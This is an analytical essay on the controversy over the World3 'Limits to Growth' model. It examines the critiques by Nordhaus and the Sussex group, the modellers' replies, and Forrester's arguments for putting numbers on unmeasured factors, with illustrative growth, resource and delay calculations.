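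The 1974 technical report gives data for many of World3's tables, so the charge of measurement without data is false for World3. Nordhaus later called the documentation extremely careful and granted that the team seemed to have calibrated some equations, such as those for population, to available data. Bardi treats this as a retreat. He also points out that the Sussex group, which examined World3's data in detail and found some of them insufficient, never said there were none. Cassen and Cointe call the data "sparse and imperfect", which seems about right.

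The remaining complaint was that nobody had used econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to fit equations to data. John Sterman, a system dynamicist whom Bardi quotes, is just as strict, calling it "sloppy and lazy" to ignore numerical data or statistical tools when they are appropriate. Statistical estimation could have improved World3's equations for investment, labour and capital, where long data series existed and where Donella Meadows herself was least comfortable, but it could not have produced the upper end of the pollution curves, which lies far beyond the historical data.

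### The second paper

Nordhaus returned to the subject in *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992), after *Beyond the Limits* was published. The new book did not print the model's equations either, so he had to work them out from a computer program that its authors supplied. He identified seven changes since 1972. For instance, the authors had cut the lifetime of farmland from 6,000 years to 1,000 because of erosion, lowered resource use per unit of output, and allowed industry to invest in pollution control. But the model still did not include continuing technical progress or allow plentiful inputs to replace scarce ones.

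He did not rerun World3 with these features added. He built a much smaller growth model that declines for similar reasons, and changed that instead. Output Y depends on technology H, labour L, natural resources R, land T and capital K:

Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

The exponents are the approximate shares of income that go to each input. The amount of land is fixed, and capital grows in step with output. If population grows at a rate n, resource use falls at a rate μ and technology improves at a rate h, output per person grows at

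g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) / 0.8

Nordhaus assumed that population grows by 1 percent a year and resource use falls by 0.5 percent a year. Without technical progress, output per person then falls by 0.31 percent a year, or about 27 percent in a century. Progress of 0.25 percent a year is enough to stop the decline. He put the historical rate in developed countries at 1 to 2 percent. At 1 percent, output per person would be about two and a half times its starting level after a century. This argument was more definite than the one he made in 1974, when he told Oltmans that nobody could say for sure what rate of progress would keep the system viable.

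The threshold also depends on the formula's assumption that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, equals 1. Halving resource use then reduces output by only 7 percent if the other inputs stay the same, and depletion never halts production as long as some resources are left. With an elasticity below 1, every unit of output needs some minimum amount of resources. Unless technology reduces that minimum, output must eventually shrink as fast as the resource supply.

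Nordhaus called this a lethal condition and listed three others: land that is essential for food, a population that grows whenever income rises, and pollution with a catastrophic threshold. The last of these has a simple formula. Suppose that industry emits ν units of a pollutant per unit of output, that nature removes a fraction α of the accumulated stock each year, and that disaster strikes if the stock exceeds P*. The highest output the world can sustain is then

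Y* = α × P* / ν

This limit rises only with a cleaner process, one with a lower ν, and not with general technical progress. For illustration, Nordhaus assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would be catastrophic and that industry could not reduce its emissions per unit of output. World output could then never rise more than about a quarter above its 1992 level. He stressed that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic.

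He concluded that economic models could not settle the dispute, and that critics would have gone too far if they had called the pessimistic outcome impossible. The answer depended on facts about technology, population and substitution. His tone had changed considerably since 1973, and his conclusion also exposes a weakness in his alternative. He had good data on past productivity and income shares, but none on how well capital and ingenuity replace natural resources when hardly any are left, because no economy has been in that position. An elasticity of 1 under those conditions is as much a guess as World3's curve for heavy pollution, and by his own account the outcome depends on it.

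Nordhaus's criticism of the sensitivity tests holds up better. The modellers had doubled the resource stock, doubled farm yields and removed the limits on pollution, and reported that the model usually still collapsed. Nordhaus replied that this was unsurprising because none of the tests changed the lethal conditions. Changing the numbers but not the equations cannot show whether the equations cause the collapse.

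He added that even very simple non-linear models can behave chaotically, so that a tiny change in the starting values produces a completely different path. He demonstrated this with a three-equation model of births and output. The example is a reason for caution about complex models, but he offered no run of World3 that behaved this way, so it does not establish that World3 is chaotic.

In the published exchange, Nordhaus and Dennis Meadows also disagreed about units. *Beyond the Limits* proposed a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person a year, which it described as roughly South Korea's level. Nordhaus answered that South Korea's output per person in 1990 was $7,190. Meadows wrote to him that he had misread the passage, and that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted this to about $1,900 of GNP per person in 1990 prices, still less than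 a tenth of the level in rich countries. He also objected that the production of consumer goods does not appear in the model. Output is among the best-measured quantities in economics, but World3's "industrial output" matches no category in the national accounts, so readers could not tell what standard of living *Beyond the Limits* was recommending.

System dynamicists were not impressed by the second paper. Lane (2019), in *New Truths Begin as Heresies*, calls it "detailed, hectoring" and finds that Nordhaus still had trouble with stocks, flows and how the model behaves over time. This criticism has some merit, since his substitute model has no delays and cannot overshoot. He explained overshoot as oscillation that one should expect from any large system of such equations, and otherwise ignored it. But delay was central to the modellers' argument. Even if technology improves fast enough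 on average, a society that reacts twenty years late may do serious damage in the meantime.

### What quantification adds

In 1973 Nordhaus mocked Forrester for predicting, with little reference to theory or data, that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990. Lane insists that the world models were meant to give insight into policy and did not forecast anything, though he admits that people easily mistake such insights for forecasts. Numbers make this mistake more likely. A curve that peaks in 1990 looks like a finding, even if it rests on the same guesses as a statement that growth will run into trouble some time in the next century, which sounds like an opinion.

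Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, took up this problem for RAND, an American policy research organisation. A precise number has many digits or a narrow range, while an accurate number is close to the truth, and a computer can easily produce precise numbers that are inaccurate. Allen examined what Forrester and Meadows regarded as a valid model and what role they thought quantification plays in making a model accurate. She also described two modified versions of the world model and the standards their builders had used to judge the original. She concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the world model's value as a policy tool, and that such models needed much more scientific work before policymakers could rely on them.

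Her criticism is narrower than Nordhaus's and harder to rebut. Putting a number on a guess lets others see it, change it and rerun the model, as Nordhaus did with World2, but it adds no knowledge about the world. The defence that World2 was only meant to start a debate is consistent with Allen's view, but the modellers also recommended that the world stop growing, and accuracy matters for such a recommendation.

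*The World Model Controversy* (Myrtveit, 2005) concludes that the two sides disagreed about theories, principles and values as well as facts. More data could therefore have settled only part of the dispute. For example, an economist who expects shortages to raise prices and prompt inventions will include technical progress in a model by default, while a system dynamicist who expects people to respond too late will include a delay.

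### Keen's counter-charge

Nordhaus later studied the economics of climate change, for which he received the Nobel prize in economics in 2018. Bardi notes that Nordhaus's climate model, DICE, also runs far into the future, which had been one of his objections to Forrester's work. The economist Steve Keen goes further in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2021). He quotes the 1973 paper's demands for evidence and argues that Nordhaus's own estimates of climate damage do not meet them. The environmental campaigner Willer (2023) submitted Keen's paper as testimony to the Oregon legislature.

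Keen's main example is a 1991 paper in which Nordhaus divided the American economy into sectors by their sensitivity to warming. Nordhaus classed about 3 percent of national output as highly sensitive, 10 percent as moderately sensitive, and 87 percent as negligibly affected. The last group included manufacturing and mining (26 percent), trade and other services (28 percent) and government services (14 percent). He gave heart surgery and microprocessor production as examples of work in carefully controlled environments. Keen objects that Nordhaus simply assumed warming does not affect whatever happens indoors or underground. According to Keen, later studies kept this assumption for most of these sectors, and it still shaped the 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That report put the losses from about 2°C of additional warming at 0.2 to 2 percent of income.

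Keen also attacks a method other economists used, which compares hot and cold places today and treats the difference as the effect of warming over time. He illustrates it with data on American states. In the curve he fits, a state 4°C warmer or cooler than the national average has about 5 percent less output per person, and the correlation is weak. Applying this curve to climate change assumes that heating the whole planet by 4°C has the same effect as moving one state a little further south. Florida is poorer than New York for many reasons besides its temperature. Forrester and his colleagues made much the same complaint in 1974 about the birth-rate graph, saying that Nordhaus had ignored the other variables behind his data.

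For his 1991 estimate, Nordhaus took the size of each sector from national income statistics, which are far better than anything Forrester had for pollution, but he guessed the effect of warming on each sector. Keen's examples still establish a double standard. Nordhaus rejected World2 because Forrester had validated neither its assumptions nor its predictions, and then assumed, also without validation, that warming would have a negligible effect on 87 percent of the economy.

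Keen's criticisms provide no evidence for World2's tables. Even if Nordhaus underestimated the damage from warming, Forrester may still have overestimated the effect of crowding on births or of depletion on output. Keen condemns the climate estimates for failing to meet the standard that Nordhaus set in 1973, so his argument depends on that standard, which most of World2's curves also fail to meet.

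## The Sussex critique and the modellers' reply

In 1973 Nordhaus could read only World2's equations, but a group at the University of Sussex worked from World3 itself. The university's Science Policy Research Unit, which studies how technology develops and how governments can steer it, invited Donella and Dennis Meadows to visit in July 1972, four months after *Limits* came out. The Meadowses supplied technical reports on the model. MacNeil (2025) recounts in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, a history of the unit's early methods, that Dennis Meadows left thinking his hosts broadly agreed with him. Less than a year later, thirteen researchers published fourteen chapters of criticism. The American edition of the book by Cole and colleagues, *Models of Doom*, also included a 24-page reply from the modellers.

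*American Scientist* calls the book the most carefully argued rebuttal of *Limits*, but Turner (2014) complains that some of its essays attacked the modellers personally. Following Bardi, he also rejects the technical review, arguing that it judged a non-linear model by the standards of simple linear ones. That objection doesn't apply to the group's most important test, in which they changed World3's inputs and reran the whole model.

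The two sides had more in common than the American title suggests. The Sussex group accepted that population and industry cannot grow exponentially for ever on a finite planet. Hecox reports that Christopher Freeman, the economist who led the unit, ranked the model among the "most original and ambitious constructions in the history of social science". But he doubted that the physical limits were as close as the modellers thought, and he did not want growth to stop. He wrote that technical change was "at the heart of our differences".

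### Resources, food, population and pollution

World3 treats all minerals as one fixed stock. In his chapter on resources, William Page pointed to the enormous deposits in the oceans. His colleagues Surrey and Bromley argued in a chapter on energy that the world might have three times as much oil as the modellers assumed, counting probable reserves under the sea. Oil made from coal and shale would add still more. *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (Julien and Freeman, 1974), a paper by two members of the group, summarises these chapters.

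As in the doubled-resources scenario, a bigger stock adds little time. If resource use grows by 4 percent a year, a stock that would last 250 years at the current rate of use runs out in 60, and tripling it extends that to only 86. Avoiding the limit requires the stock to keep growing or the need for it to keep falling, so the objection about resources depends on the one about technology.

The dispute over farming was similar. World3 assumes diminishing returns, so each extra dollar spent on land or fertilizer produces less additional food. Pauline Marstrand and Keith Pavitt replied that with continuing technical change, any physical limits to farm output "recede beyond the time horizon of the model". The modellers argued that people use the best soils and richest ores first, which pushes up costs. Technology had made up for this in the past, but they expected it to fall behind. Julien and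 Freeman answered that nobody knew the new long-term trends, and that empirical studies gave no support for such pessimism. They were right to ask why a favourable trend should reverse. But past progress had taken average yields only to a third of the maximum that World3 allows, so it was weak evidence about what would happen beyond that maximum.

Page (1973) also reviewed the population sector, in *Sussex 4. The population sub-system*, and found that World3's overall behaviour "is not highly sensitive" to it, even though the model is often associated with overpopulation. His main objection was that governments can change many of the sector's relationships, for instance by promoting birth control, which makes them hard to represent with fixed curves.

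In another chapter, *Sussex 11. Population forecasting*, Page (1973) examined how earlier forecasts, mainly British and American, had turned out. He concluded that nobody can know a country's long-term population with certainty. He also suggested that the MIT figures would prove too low, but they were too high. MacNeil notes that *Limits* put world population at 7 billion by 2002, when the actual figure was about 6.3 billion. The error supports Page's general warning about uncertainty.

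In the harshest chapter, on pollution, Marstrand and Craig Sinclair concluded that World3 had not advanced the understanding of pollution or of its effects on the rest of the system. They disagreed with the modellers about how much persistent pollution the planet can absorb. They also feared that combining all pollutants into one stock would distract people from urgent local problems that could still be solved. Hecox describes the critics' alternative, in which concentrated local pollution provokes a political reaction and richer societies demand cleaner surroundings. On this view, emissions could fall by much more than the three-quarters that the modellers allowed in their optimistic runs.

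This mechanism works best when victims can see where the pollution comes from. They can with smoke over a city, but carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, and most of its effects come later and elsewhere. Sinclair did discuss effects on the climate. He argued that the uncertainty was often too great to recommend a safe level, and that with so few reliable data, anyone's assumptions about pollution depended heavily on judgement. Both points were fair, but neither is a reason to think existing levels were safe.

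Sam Cole and Ray Curnow, who ran the computer tests, made the strongest statement about missing data. They wrote that without firm evidence on the links between pollution, farming and industry, "any relationship assumed in the model must be arbitrary". MacNeil considers this a rhetorical exaggeration, because the Sussex group agreed that such links exist. The modellers accused the group of attacking "the straw man of perfection" and argued that society has to act on the best models it can build now. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands perfect data, but it does not show that World3 was good enough to support a recommendation to end growth. The computer tests are the way to check whether the missing evidence affects the conclusions.

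### The capital sector

Julien and Freeman concentrated on capital. The group's tests had shown that the results depended far more on the capital and resource inputs than on the others, and the capital sector had many weaknesses.

The sector uses several fixed assumptions. Industrial capital lasts 14 years on average, and service capital lasts 18. Each dollar of yearly output needs three dollars of capital in industry and one dollar in services, however large the economy becomes. Consumers take 43 percent of industrial output. Investment is divided between industry, services and farming according to a pattern that the modellers took from 58 non-communist countries in 1968. The model also assumes that preferences at a given income never change.

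Julien and Freeman objected that the lifetimes came from data for a single year, 1967, and partly reflected tax rules for writing off equipment. The capital-output ratio came from an American study, but the economist Simon Kuznets had found industrial ratios between 2 and 8 even among the most industrialized countries. They also doubted that countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia would follow the investment pattern of richer ones, since the United States had not followed Britain's. Keen later criticised climate economics for the same step, inferring changes over time from differences between places.

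A simple formula shows how much these numbers matter. If industry reinvests a share s of its output, needs k dollars of capital per dollar of output, and has capital that lasts L years, its capital grows at the rate

growth = s/k − 1/L

If s is 36 percent, an illustrative figure, and k and L have their World3 values of 3 and 14, industry grows by 4.9 percent a year. It would grow by 10.9 percent a year if k were 2, and shrink by 2.6 percent a year if k were 8.

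The modellers' evidence for the 14-year lifetime was that World3 fails without it. Meadows had calculated that a 21-year lifetime would bring the collapse forward to 1970, which had not happened. Julien and Freeman thought this a poor substitute for discussing the data. The size of the effect is plausible because the longer lifetime adds 2.4 percentage points to yearly growth and makes the capital stock about five times as large after 70 years.

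The check rules out 21 years only if the other inputs stay the same. With a capital-output ratio of 3.7, a lifetime of 21 years also gives growth of about 5 percent, so growth data alone can't determine either number. The two pairs of values differ in how much capital extraction can take before industry stops growing, which is about 40 percent with World3's values and about 50 percent with the other pair. But World3's table raises this share from 20 to 50 percent while the remaining resources fall from 40 to 30 percent of the original stock. The share therefore rises from 40 to 50 percent while only about 3 percent of the original stock is used. The Sussex group was right that the evidence was poor, but the alternative values would only delay the decline a little and would not change the behaviour mode.

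Julien and Freeman also noticed that the modellers recommended making goods last longer, although longer-lived capital hastens the collapse in World3. These positions are compatible because durable machines leave more output for expansion in a growing economy, but reduce the material needed for replacements if society holds the capital stock constant, as in the stabilized world.

The criticism of the capital-output ratio has held up well. The Sussex group criticised the constant ratio and the small role of labour in 1973, and Donella Meadows later named both among the assumptions that worried her most.

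### Adding technical progress

The modellers argued that an improvement in one sector tends to cause trouble in another. More resources, for example, allow more industry, which causes more pollution. The Sussex group tested this by changing several sectors at once, and Cole and Curnow (1973) published the result in *An evaluation of the world models*. In their run, society mines the oceans, makes goods last longer, recycles more, extends pollution control and adopts new policies to raise food production. Julien and Freeman report that population then continues to rise until at least 2150, half a century after World3's usual end date. According to Freeman, continuous progress in every part of the model "has the effect of indefinitely postponing the catastrophes". Nordhaus reached a similar result when he added technical progress to his simplified World2.

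The modellers' own technology scenario also improves several sectors together, but mostly in a single step, and growth still ends before 2100. The effect of continuous progress is easiest to calculate for resources. Suppose that resources would last 250 years at the initial rate of use, that output grows by 4 percent a year, and that resource use per unit of output falls at a steady rate. The rates below are examples, not the ones Cole and Curnow used.

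| Yearly fall in resource use per unit of output | Years until the supply runs out |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60 |
| 2% | 90 |
| 3% | 125 |
| 4% | 250 |
| 4.4% or more | never |

A single cut to a quarter, as in the 1972 scenario, would make the supply last 93 years. Progress that is slower than growth also only delays when the supply runs out, but if progress is even slightly faster than growth, the limit disappears. Whether there is a resource crisis therefore depends largely on whether the assumed rate of progress is higher than the assumed rate of growth.

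The modellers understood this. They remarked, somewhat sarcastically, that exponential growth naturally becomes possible once a model contains "exponential technologies". They refused to treat technology as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force". In their view, it depends on social decisions and arrives late and in jumps.

The point about delay is the strongest part of this reply. In the example, efficiency has to improve by 4.4 percent a year if the improvement begins at once, 5 percent if society waits 20 years, and 7.3 percent if it waits 40. Hecox noted in 1976 that the critics had not explained why they ignored the time people take to recognise a problem. Progress that continues regardless of scarcity avoids this delay, because nobody has to notice a problem first. But such automatic progress is harder to assume for pollution control, which firms have little reason to pay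 for until someone complains or a government requires it.

The reply does not successfully defend a claim in *Limits*, quoted by Julien and Freeman, that even the most optimistic estimates of technology's benefits had failed to prevent an eventual decline. Cole and Curnow made more optimistic estimates, and the decline did not come within the period they simulated. The modellers could reject those estimates as unrealistic, but that would be a judgement about technology, not a result from World3. Curnow discussed his tests in a June 1973 television programme that also featured Dennis Meadows (BBC Open University, 1973). Later researchers varied many more of the inputs at once.

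### Running the model backwards

Cole and Curnow also ran the model back in time to see whether it would reproduce the past. It gave a larger population for 1880 than for the 1970s. Meadows replied that the exercise was meaningless because it reversed the sense of every parameter, so that deaths, for instance, would increase the population. Cole and Curnow answered in the journal *Nature* that a model without random elements can run backwards without this reversal. Their answer concerned World2, since its title refers to the "World Dynamics Model".

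Cole and Curnow were right that the calculation is possible, but the result is weak evidence against the model. For example, a stock that gains 5 units and loses 5 percent of its contents each year settles at 100 units. If it starts at 101, the difference shrinks to about 0.01 after 90 years. If the calculation runs backwards, the same difference grows about a hundredfold. A measurement of 101 in 1970 instead of 100 therefore gives a stock of about 200 in 1880, even though the equation is exactly right. World2 has many loops of this kind, and nobody knew the 1970 values precisely.

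Turner therefore dismisses the backward run as an unnecessary requirement. A forward run from an earlier date, such as 1850, would have been a fairer test because it would have used the equations in the direction Forrester wrote them to run.

In *Anomalies and Social Experience*, a sociological study of this dispute, Bloomfield (1985) compared how the two sides handled the awkward result with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of how mathematicians deal with counter-examples. He also related their responses to the social experience of the people involved. One response Lakatos described is to declare that the counter-example doesn't count. Meadows's reply looks like this kind of response, though it had good mathematical grounds.

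### "Malthus in, Malthus out"

Freeman's opening chapter has the title "Malthus with a Computer". Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the supply of food. "Malthus in, Malthus out" adapts the programmers' saying about garbage, and Julien and Freeman use it for the charge that pessimistic data and rigid relationships can only produce pessimistic results. The argument has four premises:

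1. Population and industrial capital grow exponentially until something stops them.
2. Farmland, resources and the capacity to absorb pollution are fixed, or expand only at rising cost.
3. Prices, inventions and social values do not adjust enough to relieve scarcity.
4. Relief in one sector causes trouble in another.

Growth must then end at one limit or another. The critics concluded that the computer had merely returned what the modellers had put in.

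Julien and Freeman accepted that exponential growth was possible but pointed out that output in several industries had followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Services were also taking a growing share of rich economies, and many services need few materials and pollute little. World3 is less rigid on this point than the slogan implies, because its exponential growth results from births and investment, and desired family size falls as income rises. But industry in the model has no tendency of its own to level off.

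The Sussex critics did not dispute that a finite planet has limits, or that land for food and housing would eventually run short if population kept growing. They disputed how fast the world was approaching those limits and how much time it had to change course, both of which depend on numbers for which there was little evidence.

The charge that World3 leaves out human responses is only partly true. The modellers explained in their 2004 edition that the original version included health care, birth control, agricultural improvement, and the discovery and substitution of resources. It did not assume recycling, pollution control, erosion control or unusually high yields, but users could switch these on at a chosen date. In the standard run, pollution therefore rises for decades without people taking any new action against it.

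The modellers also had a reason for omitting prices. A shortage raises prices, which leads people to respond, so a model can link the shortage directly to the response. Julien and Freeman objected that price changes have psychological effects of their own and often amplify the change in supply. Prices may also alter the delay between the shortage and the response, which matters a great deal in World3. Traders who expect a shortage can bid up the price years beforehand, giving firms more time to find substitutes. If traders do not foresee the shortage, the price gives no early warning. World3 cannot represent this difference because its direct link fixes the delay in advance. Resources' *limits to the growth debate*, written four years after the book, listed the neglect of prices among its defects and counted *Models of Doom* among the convincing refutations.

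Cole and Curnow's combined run tests the claim that easing problems in one sector causes problems in another. The result suggests that this is true when technology improves one sector at a time, but can be false when technology improves all sectors together and keeps improving them.

The slogan is a largely accurate description of how World3 works, but it applies to every model of this type. Cole and Curnow's run also returned what they had put in. The slogan does show that World3 can't serve as independent evidence that limits are near, because the modellers supplied the limits.

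The four premises also don't lead to a collapse by themselves. They imply only that growth ends, and it could level off gently. Overshoot requires delay, and Julien and Freeman, writing in French, called World3's delays fixed and "more or less arbitrary", adding that real delays vary from sector to sector. The Sussex group should have given the delays more attention, because a critic who accepted every limit in the model could still have questioned the collapse.

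### Jahoda's postscript

Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who chaired the project, wrote the last chapter. She argued that the model left out people's constant, purposeful adaptation through politics, social life, the economy and technology. She wrote that there were no historical examples of a sudden break in the physical properties of the world, but many in human behaviour. Such breaks come when people find social constraints intolerable, have unfulfilled aspirations or lose confidence in their rulers. She described human inventiveness in changing social arrangements as "without limits, even if not without hazards".

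Cole and Curnow called relationships without firm evidence arbitrary, yet Jahoda wanted more attention to processes for which the evidence was even weaker. Researchers can measure mercury in fish, but nobody had measured the rate at which a loss of confidence in governments leads to lower emissions. Julien and Freeman made both complaints in one paper, questioning the time series behind World3 and objecting that it neglects changes in values.

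The two complaints can be reconciled by arguing that omitting an effect amounts to setting it at zero, and that zero was the least plausible value. The *Limits* team had used the same reasoning to include the effect of pollution on lifespan. Each side relied on this argument when it suited its own case. If the argument is good, it supports both Jahoda's social responses and the modellers' pollution curve, while a lack of data disqualifies either both or neither.

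A more sceptical reading of Jahoda is that if human behaviour is as changeable as she said, no one should simulate a century of it. Her complaint and the one about data would then support the same conclusion. But this reading would also rule out Cole and Curnow's run to 2150, and with it the group's evidence that technology can postpone the catastrophes.

Modellers can add a social response to such a model. Hecox cites "World Dynamics: Social Feedback May Give Hope for the Future", which Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries published in *Nature* in 1972, as an example of work that reached quite different conclusions from equally plausible assumptions.

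The modellers had kept such feedback out of the standard run to show what would happen if societies did not change course. Building the change into the equations would have hidden the choice they were asking readers to make. The Sussex authors disagreed among themselves about this. Sinclair thought the MIT approach ruled out better social control, while Harvey Simmons, a political scientist, wrote that Forrester and his colleagues were stressing the need for political solutions. Page read the work much as its authors did, as a picture of what could happen without drastic change.

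This defence works for the standard run but not for the statement that collapse is the most probable outcome of present trends. Present trends already included political reactions to pollution, and Pavitt argued that if historical patterns of social, political and technical change continued, there would be no crisis of the kind the models showed. A run that stops political reactions in 1970 drops one of these trends while continuing others. Jahoda was right on this point, even though she gave no figure.

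She also warned readers not to conclude from the modellers' mistakes that they could relax. But she feared that the doomsday curves might paralyse decision-makers whose actions could prove the curves wrong.

### Optimism as an assumption

The modellers called World3's critics too optimistic. The Sussex group admitted that some of its changes to the model "could be criticised as being over-optimistic", but defended them as an antidote to the pessimism of *Limits*. In 1974 the geographer David Harvey attributed the difference between the two sets of results largely to one team's pessimism and the other's optimism.

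In the energy chapter, the group considered it reasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion power within 30 years, followed by practically inexhaustible cheap energy. If fusion took longer, unconventional fuels such as Alberta's oil sands would still be available. MacNeil points out that workable fusion power had still not arrived fifty years later, and that extracting oil from the sands has done great environmental damage. The group was right that more oil would become available, but in the model this would relieve one sector while increasing pollution in another, as the modellers had argued. Adrian Smith and Adrian Ely, who work at the Sussex unit today, have written that their predecessors' faith in technology "has not aged well".

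MacNeil accuses the group of a double standard for making a "fetish" of precise data when it examined World3 and then asking readers to have faith in technical change. He also traces the emphasis on data into Freeman's later work on measuring innovation, and believes that the unit's optimism became a habit of the whole field. MacNeil is open about his opposition to growth, and he sometimes judges the Sussex group more harshly than its statements justify. Freeman, for instance, took the danger seriously enough to propose spending on research as insurance in case *Limits* was right.

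The double standard is real, but the two kinds of assumption were not equally weak. Economists had measured technical progress over a century, so extending that trend was a better-founded guess than drawing the far end of World3's damage curves, which covered levels of persistent pollution far above any yet observed. The evidence was much weaker for progress in pollution control and recycling, where nobody had a comparable record, and it did not show that progress could continue in every sector at once for two centuries.

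How serious this weakness is depends on what the Sussex runs were for. Julien and Freeman say the group wanted to test the model's realism and sensitivity, not to make new predictions. For that purpose the added progress only had to be defensible, and the runs show that World3's collapse depends on how the modeller treats technology. But Freeman also claimed that physical constraints were less pressing than the MIT team believed. That claim holds only if the progress occurs, and the runs are no better evidence of that than the standard run is of the collapse.

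## The case for putting a number on what is not measured

The modellers defended particular equations against Nordhaus and the Sussex group, but they also made a general case for estimating what nobody had measured. Forrester worked out most of it ten years before World2, while he was still modelling companies. He argued that leaving a factor out is itself a guess, that people already base decisions on guesses they never write down, and that a model can be useful without forecasting anything.

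### Leaving a factor out

In *Models*, a chapter of his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*, Forrester complained that modellers often leave out important influences on decisions because nobody has measured them. Leaving an influence out gives the same results as setting its effect to zero, which he called "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". The argument also assumes that the influence has some effect.

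A particular estimate can still be more wrong than leaving the effect out, which amounts to a guess of zero. An estimate in the right direction is closer to the truth than zero only if it is less than twice the true effect. By Donella Meadows's own grading, some of World3's numbers could be off by more than a factor of two. At a pollution index of 85, for example, World3's curve cuts life expectancy by 52.5 percent, which is better than leaving pollution out only if the true loss is more than about 26 percent.

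A guess in the wrong direction is always worse than zero, and in the case of crowding and lifespan even the direction was open to dispute. A wrong delay can do as much damage. Suppose that a society corrects a fraction k of some imbalance each year, but acts on information that is τ years old:

yearly change in the imbalance = −k × (the imbalance τ years ago)

If the correction rate times the delay (k × τ) is below about 0.37, the imbalance disappears smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the society overshoots and swings back and forth before it settles. Above 1.57, the swings keep growing. With a correction of 5 percent a year, delays of 5, 20 and 40 years produce these three outcomes in order. So a modeller who correctly includes a response and its strength can still get the wrong behaviour mode by getting the delay wrong.

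Forrester thought people often know more about extreme conditions than about normal ones, and that knowing the ends of a curve helps them draw the middle. This works for food, since nobody survives without any, but not for pollution at a hundred times its 1970 level, because nobody knew what that would do.

Donella Meadows repeated Forrester's argument in her answers to the questionnaire in *Groping in the dark* and gave further reasons for including unmeasured factors. In her kind of model, a correct feedback loop is often enough to reproduce general tendencies, even if its numbers are inaccurate. Writing down a belief about an unmeasured factor also encourages others to test it. And modellers can find out whether a factor is worth measuring only by including it and varying it. This last reason is the strongest, because it holds even if the guess at the factor's value is bad. But it justifies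 the guess only as a step in research, and is no reason to rely on it when advising governments.

Peter Roberts, who represented a British government model at the same conference, thought modellers should stay away from areas where their ignorance is profound. With fertility, for example, he preferred to try out different assumptions about population growth rather than insert a doubtful mechanism. This answers part of Forrester's argument, since a modeller who leaves out the mechanism can still let the population grow. But then neither hunger nor wealth affects births in the model.

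Onno Rademaker, a Dutch critic of World3, agreed with Meadows, provided that the guess was unavoidable, the modeller did not hide it, and the modeller did everything possible to limit the harm if it was wrong. As a compromise, he suggested that the program could print a warning whenever a poorly understood mechanism might start to matter, and people would then study the situation by other means. This idea suits rare events better than World3's pollution curves, which would have triggered the warning almost as soon as the simulation passed 1970.

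Forrester's argument that leaving out a variable sets its effect at zero also applies to World3's own omissions. Meadows and colleagues point out that none of the seven global models of the 1970s included wars, armaments, political leaders or religion. By Forrester's reasoning, World3 therefore assumes that war has no effect, which is surely wrong. The team also left out prices, but it explained how this would bias the results. Real prices may give late or misleading signals of scarcity, so a model without them probably makes the world look more stable than it is. Leaving a variable out and stating the likely bias can be more informative than including an invented curve.

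### Mental models and written equations

Forrester's second argument starts from the premise that nobody can make a decision without a model. A minister who votes on a budget has a few ideas about how the economy works, and those ideas are a model. *Quo Vadis, U.N.O.?*, a 1971 review of *World Dynamics* in the journal *International Associations*, quotes him at length on the weaknesses of such mental models. They are vague, incomplete and change during a conversation. People in the same meeting use different ones without noticing.

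His other premise was that people notice the pressures, fears and habits at work in each part of a social system but are nearly useless at predicting what the parts will do together. He thought a computer could work that out without error. *The Limits to Growth* likewise says that the brain can follow only a limited number of interactions at once. If this is right, it is better to write the guesses down and let a computer trace their consequences than to leave them in people's heads.

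Meadows and colleagues also saw strengths in mental models, which they thought people use for at least 99.99 percent of their decisions and probably should. Mental models contain rich knowledge of motives and values, and people can use them to weigh things that have no common unit, such as the beauty of a standing tree and the price of its timber. Soft variables are meant to represent this kind of knowledge, but a modeller may lose much of it by turning it into a curve.

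The 1971 review quotes an unnamed member of the Club of Rome who called Forrester's method an "exotic device" for confirming the investigator's prejudices. The procedure the review describes makes this a reasonable worry. Forrester discussed the relationships with experts to varying degrees, wrote them according to his own judgement, ran the model, and then asked experts whether its behaviour looked plausible. Experts who already expected a collapse would probably have judged a simulated one plausible.

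The Sussex group used the term "computer fetishism" for a related danger, that of crediting a computer model with an authority that the mental models behind it lack. Dawes (2023), in *Computational modelling and sustainable development*, thinks the enormous growth of computer modelling since then has largely overcome this concern. But the success of modelling in other fields cannot make a curve more trustworthy if there is no way to check it.

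A more modest argument is that critics can at least inspect written equations. For World3, they could not do so until the documentation was published in 1974. Resilience's *Cassandra and the limits to growth* counters that the 1972 book explained the model over several pages, with diagrams, before it showed the first graph. But the diagrams show which quantities affect one another, and much of the dispute was about how strong those effects are. Nobody could rerun the model from the diagrams. For two years, most readers had to trust World3's numbers as they would have had to trust an expert's intuition.

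Donella Meadows called the documentation of global models a disgrace and said that no model, including her own, had documentation that was clear, easy to obtain and published in time. Popular interest had added to the problem by creating pressure to publish results before the documentation. Forrester's later group at MIT showed that this was avoidable by having a technical paper with the exact equations ready whenever a member gave a speech based on model results.

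Inspection did prove valuable once it was possible. Donella Meadows said the Sussex group ran tests that her own team's biases would never have suggested. She considered most of those tests meaningless, but they taught her team things about World3 that it had not fully understood. She recommended that sponsors hand every model to its "strongest ideological enemies". A 2012 article in American Scientist reports that going through World3's equations did not increase its author's confidence in the model's predictive power. Neither exercise would have been possible with a mental model. The argument is therefore a good reason to write equations down and publish them, though it cannot show that the resulting model is good enough to act on.

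### Behaviour and forecasts

The third argument concerns what a model is for. Forrester wrote in 1961 that people should judge a model by whether it reproduces a system's characteristic behaviour, such as stability, growth, oscillation and the tendency to amplify disturbances, and not by whether it predicts the system's state on a given date. This assumes that the behaviour depends mainly on feedback and delay and much less on exact numbers, and that knowing the behaviour is enough to choose between policies.

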